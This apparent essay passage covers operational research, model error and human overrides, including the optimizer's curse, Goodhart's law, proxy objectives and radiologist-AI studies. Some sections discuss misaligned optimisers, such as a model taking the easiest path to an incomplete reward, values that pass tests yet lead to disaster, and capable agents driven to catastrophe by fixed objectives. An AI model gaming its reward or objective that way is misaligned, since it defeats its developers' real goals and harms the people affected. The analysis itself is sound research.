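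The most detailed answer came from Rolfe Tomlinson, who had worked in OR at Britain's National Coal Board. In *Some dangerous misconceptions concerning operational research and applied systems analysis*, Tomlinson (1981) adopted Ackoff's word "mess" and agreed that the mess is at the centre of the work. He wrote that the model is "essential but it is not central". A partial model can still support a valid analysis if the analyst states its assumptions and deficiencies. A model that tries to include everything may be less credible than a simple one, because each addition brings new parameters and assumptions.

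Tomlinson also reported that, over several years, only 15 per cent of the tasks of the Coal Board's OR group were problem solving in the sense of meeting a clear request with a definite answer, although the financial returns were more than twice the group's costs. Most of the other tasks gave managers a better understanding of their situation, and the managers supported this work enthusiastically. If the Coal Board was typical, Ackoff was attacking a use of models that made up only a small part of good practice. But it may not have been typical, and Tomlinson was describing his own former group.

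### Britain and the United States

Ackoff had more influence in Britain, where his criticism encouraged soft OR, in which the people affected by a situation build diagrams of it together, compare their views and agree on what to do, usually without equations. Dyson, O'Brien and Shah, in *Soft OR and Practice*, found that several leading developers of soft OR had cited or credited his work. One of them, Peter Checkland, devised a method in which people write short definitions of what a system is for, each from a different point of view. Pidd applied this method to the OR Society and got definitions of it as, among other things, an exclusive sect, a service provider and a band of evangelists. Each definition implies a different measure of the society's success, which illustrates Ackoff's complaint about values.

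The criticism may also have applied less to British OR. Practitioners told a commission set up by the OR Society in 1983 that they made little explicit use of the traditional mathematical techniques. Pidd points out that most British graduate courses already included projects inside organisations.

In the United States, some researchers argued that work without a quantitative model was not OR. Dyson and colleagues cite a 1980 article by Robert Machol that rejected a soft OR case study on those grounds. They also cite a later complaint by John Mingers that the leading American journals' editorial policies work against such papers. By 1987 Ackoff had been out of the profession for years. "I did not abandon it; it abandoned me," he wrote in a post-mortem for the journal *Operations Research*.

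Ackoff's prediction that OR would die was only partly right. Two decades later, Pidd found OR graduates in demand across the British economy, but usually under titles such as business analyst, while the professional societies had barely grown in twenty years. This outcome is closer to the conjecture in *Changing the Future of Operations Research*, a 1979 American article, that other fields might absorb OR until it lost its identity. Pidd also thought Ackoff had underestimated mathematics. Large optimisation models had become important in dynamic pricing, where a company keeps adjusting its prices to demand, and Pidd counted this as strategic work. But he agreed with Ackoff that new and important messes needed the design-and-invent approach.

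### From managers to machines

Ackoff wrote about management, but his argument can reasonably be extended to handovers between machines and people, because an automated system also acts on whatever scores best in its model. In OR, however, a manager usually considers the model's results before anyone acts on them. Tomlinson describes managers who weigh the analyst's findings against factors nobody could quantify, and who criticise the model as it develops. By the time it is complete, they may no longer need it, because they have learned to think beyond it. The owner of the self-driving car on the motorway has no such chance to learn. The car carries out the model's choice directly, and the owner joins in only when something has gone wrong.

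*Problems of Quantitative Models in Large Management Information Systems*, a 1980 reply to Ackoff, is closer to this situation. It concedes that operational researchers know about messes but argues that they keep inserting their models into large, changing systems, where events outside a model's scope will disturb its effects. How much such a disturbance matters depends on whether the missing event would have changed the best choice, which can be worked out for particular cases.

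## When does the best solution to a model fail in practice?

Suppose a delivery firm's routing program chooses between two routes each morning. Route A crosses a swing bridge and normally saves 10 minutes compared with the firm's old route, but on 5 per cent of days the bridge jams open and the van loses 90 minutes. Route B follows the ring road and always saves 6 minutes. The program's model contains distances and traffic speeds but nothing about the bridge. The program therefore scores A at 10 and B at 6, so A is the model optimum.

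A's true average is:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5

The firm would do better to take B every day. But if the bridge jammed on only 3 per cent of days, A would average 7, and the program would be right to choose it even with no information about the bridge. The two routes break even at 4 per cent. Leaving out the jams makes the forecast for A wrong in either case, but it makes the choice wrong only when the jams worsen A's average enough to put B ahead.

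### How much an inexact model can cost

Ackoff and Sasieni claimed that the optimum of a good model is a good approximation to the real optimum. A short proof makes this exact. Let V(a) be the true value of an action a, and let M(a) be its value in the model. Suppose the two differ by at most ε for every available action. Call the model optimum m and the truly best action t. Then:

- V(m) ≥ M(m) − ε, because the model is wrong about m by at most ε.
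- M(m) ≥ M(t), because m scores best in the model.
- M(t) ≥ V(t) − ε, because the model is wrong about t by at most ε.

Together these give V(m) ≥ V(t) − 2ε, so anyone who follows the model loses at most 2ε. If the routing program were always within one minute of the truth, the firm would lose at most two minutes a day by following it.

The loss can be as large as 2ε. If two actions are worth 10 and 8 and the model values both at 9, each error is 1, and breaking the tie in favour of the worse action loses 2. The loss is usually smaller. The program is wrong about route A by 5 minutes, so the bound allows a loss of 10 minutes, but choosing A over B loses only 1.

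The proof also shows that the loss depends on how far the model overestimates the action it ranks first and underestimates the best one. Adding half an hour to the estimate for every route would make the forecasts inaccurate but wouldn't change the choice. If the top-ranked action scores more than 2ε above every other action in the model, it is also the best in practice.

Ackoff and Sasieni expected the model's solution to improve on the old procedure, but the bound guarantees this only if the old procedure falls more than 2ε short of the best available. *All Around the Model*, a 1979 column in the series *Perspectives on MS Applications*, defined true optimisation as considering every factor that people can identify as significant to the situation. The bound lets designers measure significance by how much a factor changes the value of each action, and they can safely leave out a factor that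 hardly changes the value of any action.

### A small average error can hide a large one

The proof requires the model's error to be small for every action, which is hard to establish. Tests usually show that a model is accurate on average, or in most of the cases someone tried, and an optimiser may still find an exception. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that controls two railway switches as two trains approach. Of the four possible settings, three are safe, and people value them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The fourth makes the trains collide, and people value it at 0. The program has the right values for the three safe settings but values the collision at 1.0, so it chooses the collision.

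Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no setting perfect, one wrong value makes such a disaster possible. Twenty two-way switches have 1,048,576 settings, so even a test that allowed only one disagreement per million settings would be too lax.

A similar theorem holds for worlds that vary continuously. Suppose a test requires that the program's values rarely differ from people's values by more than some small amount. However strict the test is, some set of values will pass it and still lead a powerful enough optimiser to the worst possible state. Roughly, the proof constructs such a set by copying people's values and adding a tall spike at the worst state. The spike is so thin that a random test will almost never land on it, but an optimiser finds it because it searches for the highest point.

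The result shows that such values exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues call their construction unnatural and expect the most natural values that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values. Leaving a hazard out of the model is a more ordinary way to get a similar effect. Omitting the bridge, for example, raises the score of route A, the only route that uses it.

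One response is to optimise less. Cross and colleagues point to the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It chooses at random from a top-scoring share of the actions instead of always taking the highest. Suppose one action in a thousand is a disaster with a hugely inflated score. An ordinary optimiser will always choose it, but a quantilizer that draws from the top tenth will choose it one time in a hundred. When the model is right, however, the quantilizer usually misses the best action.

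### Why the winning score is usually too high

The option with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose value was overestimated, even if the estimates have no systematic flaw. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and an analyst's estimate of each has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, so an analyst who picks the highest expects about 0.85 on average from an option worth zero.

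The result is disappointing, but the choice wasn't bad, because the other two options were no better. Andrew Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* (2026) emphasises that the curse is the over-optimistic estimate, not the decision.

If the options really do differ, the best one wins more often and the disappointment shrinks. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives these figures for three options at different spacings:

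| Gap between true values | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Because of an error in their simulation, Smith and Winkler first reported an overestimate of only 0.22 at a gap of 1. The curse therefore fades more slowly as the gap widens than they reported. It also grows with the number of options, so a computer that compares thousands of timetables is more exposed to it than a manager who compares three. Among a hundred equally good options with errors of this kind, the winner's score is about 2.5 too high on average, and among a thousand it is about 3.2 too high.

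The curse can lead to a wrong choice when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose the delivery firm is choosing a site for a depot. Depots typically save £4,000 a month, with a standard deviation of £2,000 across depots. The firm estimates that a site in an unfamiliar town would save £10,000 a month, with a standard error of £4,000, and that a site it knows well would save £8,000, with a standard error of £1,000.

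The Bayesian remedy moves each estimate towards the typical value, and moves the less reliable ones further. Each estimate keeps a fraction w of its distance from the typical value:

w = (spread between depots)² / [(spread between depots)² + (standard error)²]

For the unfamiliar site, w is 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2, and the corrected estimate is £5,200. For the familiar site, w is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the corrected estimate is £7,200, so it now ranks higher. If both estimates had been equally reliable, the correction would have changed the firm's expectations but not the ranking.

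*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) draws the same distinction for randomised experiments, such as a website's comparison of several page designs. It separates the inflated estimate of the winner's performance from the regret of having picked the wrong design, which is zero whenever the best design wins. In the paper's simulations, no correction worked best in every case, and the uncorrected estimate did best when the designs differed a lot.

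Learned systems have a similar bias. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains that a decision rule that does best on past data tends to do less well on new cases, a problem related to overfitting. If the delivery firm chose the schedule that would have been cheapest last year, it should expect it to cost more this year. An inflated forecast may also affect a handover by leading a supervisor to think the machine needs less watching than it does.

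### When further optimisation stops helping

The curse is fairly mild when errors follow a bell curve, but can be much worse when very large errors are more common. Researchers study this as Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect depends on how often extreme errors occur (the tails of the error distribution).

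Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is the discrepancy. They ask what happens to G as an optimiser accepts only higher and higher values of M. If G and ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more than ξ, G keeps rising too, a case they call benign. For example, if G has variance 4, ξ has variance 1 and the two are independent, about four-fifths of each further gain in M is a gain in G.

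When extreme errors in the score are far more common than extreme successes, a very high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from an excellent action. If the errors are independent of the goal, pushing the score higher eventually does little for the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which large errors tend to accompany poor results, so further optimisation drives the goal towards its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster in their example when extreme errors are rarer, so the outcome depends on how the errors relate to the goal as well as on how common extreme errors are.

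They recommend measuring how common heavy-tailed errors are in real applications, because the theorems can't determine this. The same uncertainty applies to the argument in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that general-purpose AI is a candidate for the harmful version and needs a limit on optimisation.

### Objectives that leave something out

An objective can also omit something people care about altogether. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a machine that pursues such an objective, which they call a proxy. The proxy includes only some of the attributes of the world that matter to people. They assume that:

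- people want more of every attribute, other things being equal;
- limited resources restrict which combinations are possible, and more of any attribute uses up more of them;
- each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall;
- the proxy rises with every attribute it includes;
- the machine keeps the same proxy and eventually pushes it as high as it can go.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the proxy covers only revenue and engagement. The true value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100.

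The best mix gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero. The machine will raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce diversity and well-being to zero, for a total of about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

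Their main theorem gives a condition under which optimisation eventually takes true value below any level someone cares to name. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. An omitted attribute must also have a low enough floor. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, has a smaller example that shows why the floor matters. The true value is the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y, and resources require that:

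2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

If neither happiness (x) nor beauty (y) can fall below zero, the best state has both at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. A machine that counts only happiness raises x to about 4.25 and reduces y to zero, so the total is about 4.25. If beauty could fall to −10, x would rise only to about 4.32 and the total would be about −5.7. At that point, giving up more beauty adds almost no happiness, so lowering the floor further reduces the total by nearly as much as the floor drops.

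Neth objects that the theorem doesn't show that real floors are low enough. If both attributes start at 2 and neither can go below zero, the machine raises the total from 4 to 4.25, so optimising the incomplete objective makes things better. Neth also points out that the theorem excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit, although a proxy can do harm under those measures too.

Neth's replacement condition is easier to check. If some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today, then optimising the proxy will eventually make things worse. No state without beauty has a total above 4.25, so the condition holds if both attributes start at 3, for a total of 6, but not if both start at 2, for a total of 4. People who know a system well may be able to make this judgment even if they can't write down its true value.

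A proxy can include every attribute and still fail if it weighs them wrongly. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant program that counts both meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it may buy the cheapest ingredients, serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) makes a related point about language models trained with rewards. A model that takes the easiest path to an incomplete reward is behaving rationally given that reward, but it falls short of the developers' real goal.

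The machine's capability also matters. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as before, and if it acts at random, it will probably cause only small disruptions, because getting a change accepted takes some skill. But a highly capable agent can reach extreme outcomes that score well on an imperfect objective. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed objective about outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, while limiting its capability to the right degree yields valuable results.

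Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The machine could leave the omitted attributes unchanged, which is difficult when nobody has a list of them, or people could keep revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. Their proof that revision works assumes that the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to react. Neth replies that designers often omit an attribute because they can't measure it, so they may not know when to add it. A more modest policy is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead proposes penalising a machine for departing from an existing way of behaving. The penalty can prevent harm, but it can also rule out improvements that require the machine to try something new.

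### When a person can see what the model omits

Suppose a dispatcher at the delivery firm can override the routing program and send the van by route B. A dispatcher who always knows when the bridge has jammed will leave the program alone on 95 per cent of days and switch on the rest. The average saving is then:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 9.8

That is nearly twice what the program achieves alone. A less reliable dispatcher catches only a share h of the jams and also switches needlessly on a share f of normal days. Catching a jam turns a loss of 90 minutes into a saving of 6, a gain of 96. A false alarm costs only 4, the difference between the two routes on a normal day. The average becomes:

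5 + 4.8h − 3.8f

A dispatcher who catches 80 per cent of jams with a 20 per cent false alarm rate gets 8.08. Over a thousand days, the dispatcher makes 40 useful overrides and 190 needless ones. The overrides save about three minutes a day, but a manager who only counted mistakes would conclude that the dispatcher was usually wrong and should stop interfering.

If the dispatcher catches 30 per cent of jams and raises false alarms on 40 per cent of clear days, the average is 4.92, slightly worse than the program alone. Over a thousand days, the gain from 15 useful overrides is slightly smaller than the loss from 380 needless ones. The firm can't learn from the model which kind of dispatcher it has, so somebody has to measure h and f.

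Beating the program is also a weak test of whether the dispatcher knows anything. A dispatcher who tossed a coin every morning would average 5.5, because route B is better overall. A corrected model that included the bridge's average cost would choose B every day and save 6. The dispatcher adds something beyond this correction only by telling bad days from good ones well enough to beat 6.

The frequency of jams can reverse the result. If the bridge jammed on only 1 per cent of days, route A alone would average 9 minutes. The dispatcher who catches 80 per cent of jams and raises a false alarm on 20 per cent of the other days would lower that to about 8.98, because almost every override would come on a day when the bridge was working.

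## What do people know that the model leaves out, and how much is it worth?

In the delivery example, the only thing the dispatcher knew that the routing program didn't was whether the bridge had jammed. A real dispatcher knows much more. One customer wants delivery by nine because a clinic opens then, so the van can go there last when the clinic is shut. A certain loading bay floods after heavy rain. A driver has just phoned to say that everyone is turning back from the market square. The dispatcher would also see at once that a route was absurd if it crossed the river where there is no bridge.

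People know the purposes behind instructions, the local history and what others are doing, and they have common sense about what is plausible. For example, according to Smith, knowing that Khrushchev was visiting New York helped officials doubt the alarm at Thule.

Researchers disagree about how much such knowledge is worth. Those who have watched people at work, or questioned them closely about their work, tend to find the knowledge indispensable, but comparisons of experts' predictions with a formula's have mostly shown that the formula did at least as well.

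### What the photocopier could not detect

Suchman's (1985) thesis *Plans and Situated Actions*, published by Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, contrasted two accounts of how people act. In the first, which Suchman found in cognitive science, a person forms a plan that prescribes their actions. In the second, people respond to one another and to the situation, and a plan is a rough summary that they consult along the way. Suchman called this "situated action". On this view, plans have to be vague because nobody can foresee all the circumstances in which people will use them.

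Suchman tested the idea on a large, complicated photocopier with a computerised help system, which its designers called an "expert" system. *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2006) explains that such systems treat expertise as a body of statements about a subject plus rules for using them. *Plans and Situated Actions* draws on videotapes of people using the machine for the first time. The program guessed the user's plan from the actions it could detect, then interpreted the user's next actions in light of that guess.

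The copier's program displayed an instruction, waited, and treated the expected action as proof that the user had understood. This often failed. Sometimes a user's mistake happened to match the expected action, so the program moved on to the next instruction and the mistake surfaced only later. At other times a user misread a normal display as a sign of trouble and stopped. In an interview in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, Suchman attributed the failure to the system's very limited access to what people were doing. A colleague standing at the copier would probably have noticed the user's frown or the page lying the wrong way up.

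The videotapes are good evidence that a program can lose track of a person while every signal it receives looks normal. They don't measure how much the extra things people notice improve their decisions.

### How fire commanders use experience

People can often use context in an emergency without weighing every fact before acting. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a report for the US Army, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed commanders of firefighting crews about difficult, non-routine incidents. The interviews covered 156 decisions. In fewer than 12 per cent, the researchers found evidence that the commander had compared two or more options side by side. In over 80 per cent, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation, which brought a suitable action to mind.

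The recognition-primed decision model describes how experienced people use familiar cues to choose an action quickly. For example, a commander who has fought many fires in old terraced houses might take smoke at the eaves as a sign that flames are climbing inside the walls, and send a crew upstairs without considering other options. The commander uses a great deal of local knowledge in a few seconds but might struggle to list it for a programmer.

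Klein and colleagues relied on commanders' memories, and their figures cover how the commanders reached decisions, not how often those decisions were right. Recognition also depends on a stock of past cases, which is a partial model too. A fire that looks familiar but has an unusual cause could lead an experienced commander to the wrong action. These commanders were also already in charge of the scene, whereas someone who has been passively watching a machine may have taken in too little to recognise the situation.

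### One fact that should overturn a formula

The best-known argument for human context comes from Paul Meehl, a psychologist who usually favoured formulas. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells it from Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. An actuarial table, which predicts from how often things have happened before, gives a Professor Glotz a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on any Friday. This Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should put the chance near zero, even though the table doesn't include broken legs.

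Everyone agrees that a broken leg justifies overriding the table, but most of the facts that people notice are weaker evidence. The table gives Glotz a 90 per cent chance of going out, or odds of 9 to 1. Staying at home becomes the better guess only if the new fact is more than nine times as likely on a Friday when he stays in as on a Friday when he goes out.

A broken leg easily passes that test. Suppose instead that a colleague sees Glotz yawning, and that Glotz is twice as likely to yawn on Fridays when he stays in as on Fridays when he goes. The odds that he will go drop from 9:1 to 9:2, which is still an 82 per cent chance. The yawn is information the table lacks, but a colleague who predicts a night at home because of it will be wrong about four times in five.

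Something like this seems to happen in practice. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in a 1989 review in *Science* that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula saw too many exceptions, and that their wrong corrections outnumbered their right ones. Such a count can mislead when one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other, as it did for the dispatcher. But if predictions are scored only as right or wrong, every mistake counts the same, so clinicians who make more bad overrides than good ones are less accurate than the formula alone.

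### Formulas against experts

Meehl asked whether experts or statistical rules predict more accurately when both have the same data and there are only a few possible outcomes. The earliest study he found came from the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age and whether the prisoner had held a job, and gave each man one point for every factor in his favour. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points later committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

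Burgess also compared this score with the judgments of two prison psychiatrists in 1,000 cases. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, they were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for a simple rule that required ten points. When they expected a violation, they were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the rule. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the rule gave a prediction for everybody.

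Adding up points was therefore about as good as the better psychiatrist on each question, and later studies have mostly had similar results. In the main meta-analysis, Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 comparisons between experts and mechanical rules. By Recht's summary, the rule was more accurate by about five percentage points or more in 46 per cent of them, the expert was more accurate by that margin in just under 6 per cent, and the two were about equal in 48 per cent. A 2006 meta-analysis of 48 comparisons by Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that 52 per cent favoured statistical methods, 10 per cent favoured the clinicians, and 38 per cent were about equal. Equal accuracy is a respectable result for the experts, but in practice it often favours the rule, which is cheaper to run.

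Recht argues that under Meehl's conditions the rule wins almost by definition. A judge scores each forecaster by an average over N people:

(1/N) Σ S(pᵢ, yᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the prediction for person i, yᵢ is what happened, and S is the score for that pair. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 70 of them will keep to their parole. Anyone who has only the records does best by predicting success for all 100, and gets 70 right. A psychiatrist who predicts failure for 20 of them, with no other information, can expect to get 62 right, because 14 of those 20 will probably succeed. As long as the future resembles the past, a rule fitted to old cases will give the better predictions, and an expert who departs from it will do worse.

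The psychiatrist can beat 70 only by knowing something that isn't in the records. Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at spotting such things, but insisted on checking whether they were. Once a clinician has turned a hunch into a definite prediction, somebody can score it along with the others.

An older objection is that averages don't apply to individuals at all. The psychologist Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending, because the outcome depends on the pattern of his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill pointed out ten years later that if every patient were unique in this sense, doctors could learn nothing from earlier patients. Hill's point also applies to Glotz's broken leg, which is a reason to expect him to stay at home only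 because most other people with broken legs have done so.

Meehl's conditions also exclude much of what Suchman and Klein studied. Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions, and Recht adds that an expert may be needed to turn a patient's manner or expression into data that a rule can use. A fire commander has to work out what is burning and what could be done about it before there is any list of outcomes to predict. The experts' losses to formulas in the meta-analyses are therefore strong evidence against an expert who overrules a formula on a yes-or-no question using the same file, but much weaker evidence against a commander's judgment at a fire.

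### An experiment that separated the context from the AI

To measure what extra information is worth, researchers need to give it to experts in some cases and withhold it in others. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) did this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In their experiment, 227 professional radiologists diagnosed patients from a chest X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

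The AI, called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave the probability of each of several conditions from the image alone, without the clinical history, which contained the referring doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Such records are hard to train an AI on because privacy rules require somebody to review the text by hand. But the history can change a diagnosis. A pale patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is likely, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

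The experiment had three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists diagnosed 15 different patients in each condition, with the conditions in random order. Another 33 diagnosed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats so that they would forget the AI's earlier answers. The other 35 diagnosed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The last two versions let Agarwal and colleagues compare each radiologist's diagnoses of the same patient with and without the AI.

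Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists also read every case. A condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50 per cent, and "accuracy" in the experiment means agreement with that standard. The specialists had seen the clinical histories, which made the test harder for an AI that saw only the image. Some of the apparent benefit of the history may also come from radiologists and specialists having read the same notes. The main results still held under several other ways of constructing the standard.

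Access to the history reduced the average distance between a radiologist's probability and the standard by 4.0 per cent. That distance averaged about 22 percentage points across the experiment, so the gain was a little under one percentage point.

Showing radiologists the AI's predictions produced no significant improvement on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them and most would have done better to copy it. Seeing the predictions did influence their judgements, narrowing the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3 per cent.

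The average was flat because gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Seeing the AI's prediction helped when the predicted probability of a condition was close to zero, but hurt when it was in the middle of the range. It helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and hurt those who would otherwise have been confident that the condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested a statistical combination of the AI's prediction and the judgment of a radiologist who had seen the patient's history but not the AI's prediction. They measured performance as the chance that a forecaster gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The combination scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The radiologists' judgment therefore added information, but much of it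 was lost when they combined it with the AI's prediction themselves.

### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Agarwal and colleagues explain the loss with a formula for how people revise a belief:

log(odds with AI) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(odds without AI)

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of its prediction if the patient has the condition divided by the probability of that prediction if the patient doesn't. An ideal reasoner sets both b and d to 1 and calculates this ratio given everything they already know.

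In the version that best fits the data, b is smaller than d, meaning that radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. Giving the AI too much weight is automation bias. If d is 1, as it roughly was here, neglect alone can't make decisions worse. The radiologist adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision that changes is one the ideal reasoner would have changed too.

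The harm comes from a second mistake, which is that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a condition is as likely as not, and a radiologist sees a shadow on the image and puts the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of it. The AI also gives 3 to 1. If the two opinions were independent, the combined odds would be 9 to 1, or a probability of 90 per cent. But if the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds no information, and the probability is still 75 per cent.

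Double counting can move a judgment in the wrong direction. If the AI normally agrees closely with the radiologist and this time gives odds of only 2 to 1, the radiologist should become slightly less sure. A radiologist who treats the 2 to 1 as new evidence instead goes up to 6 to 1.

Neither ignorance nor laziness obviously explains the radiologists' automation neglect. Before they began, they studied 50 examples of the AI's output and had to answer questions about it correctly, and bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, also reports automation neglect.

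Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because radiologists make mistakes when they combine the evidence, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI.

Radiologists may also add useful information without knowing the patient's history. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compared radiologists with eight leading X-ray models on 500 images and found the models competitive with the experts overall. It then tested whether the radiologists' judgments still helped predict the diagnosis within groups of cases that the models could not usefully tell apart. The radiologists had only the image, so the measured improvement is a minimum. A hospital can also use this method to find out where its experts improve predictions before it decides which cases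 to send them.

### People and AI together, across many experiments

Radiology could be unusual. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 100 experiments from many fields and compared people working with an AI to the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which is a fairly small loss.

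The same analysis found that people with an AI did considerably better than people without one, with a g of 0.64. The two results are compatible. If people score 60 on a task, the AI scores 80 and the two together score 75, the combination does better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining them brought gains when people alone were better than the AI, and losses when the AI was better.

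Most of the AI in those experiments was of older kinds, so better systems might have produced different results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers that hardly overlapped with the first set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons contribute to the second figure, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself.

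Results were better when people and AI divided the work, for instance by taking different parts of the task. That fits the radiology findings, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis for further experiments, since the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. For this second analysis, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage.

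"The better of the two" is a demanding standard, because somebody has to know in advance which will be better. A pooled average also mixes people who know something the AI doesn't, such as that someone has a broken leg, with people who have only the information the AI used. The average is a good reason to doubt that adding a person automatically improves a machine's decisions, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular person should override a particular machine.

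### Overrides in a working hospital system

Experiments can also miss how people's habits change as they work with a machine over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery. The radiologists agreed with 97 per cent of the AI's negative findings and 84 per cent of its positive ones. They rejected 30 per cent of the positive findings at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year.

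These figures measure agreement, so they don't show whether the overrides were right. The radiologists may have learned when the software was reliable, but they may also have checked it less carefully, since each was reading nearly twice as many scans a month by the end. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no change in patient mortality, which is reassuring, but a few missed or wrongly reported blockages might not show up in the death rate.

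Some radiologists rejected half of the embolisms the AI reported, while others accepted nearly all of them. These can't both have been good policies unless the radiologists' patients or skills differed enormously. A hospital that simply lets its radiologists override the AI will get very different decisions depending on who is on duty.

### When an override is likely to help

A person who overrides a machine using only the evidence it already had will usually be less accurate than the machine, for the reason Recht gives. Human context is useful when it includes something the machine lacks, such as the clinical histories in the experiment or the police officer's authority at the motorway diversion.

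The extra fact also has to be strong enough, and how strong depends on what mistakes cost. Agarwal and colleagues assume that a radiologist should recommend treatment or follow-up when

odds of disease > (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a missed case)

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless follow-up, a follow-up is justified once the odds of disease exceed 1 to 9, or a 10 per cent chance. A radiologist who orders one at 15 per cent will usually find nothing but will still have been right to order it. Some overrides that look excessive in studies of accuracy may therefore be sensible, given the harm each kind of error does. Nobody should assume this in advance, though, because a formula can weigh those harms too.

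People also need to know what information the model has already used. A radiologist who learns from the notes that a patient has no cough can safely treat that as new information, because CheXpert does not use the notes. The radiologist should not treat a shadow on the X-ray the same way, because the AI's probability already reflects it. In the experiment, radiologists knew that the AI used only the image and still treated its prediction as independent of their own, so telling people what the model uses may not be enough.

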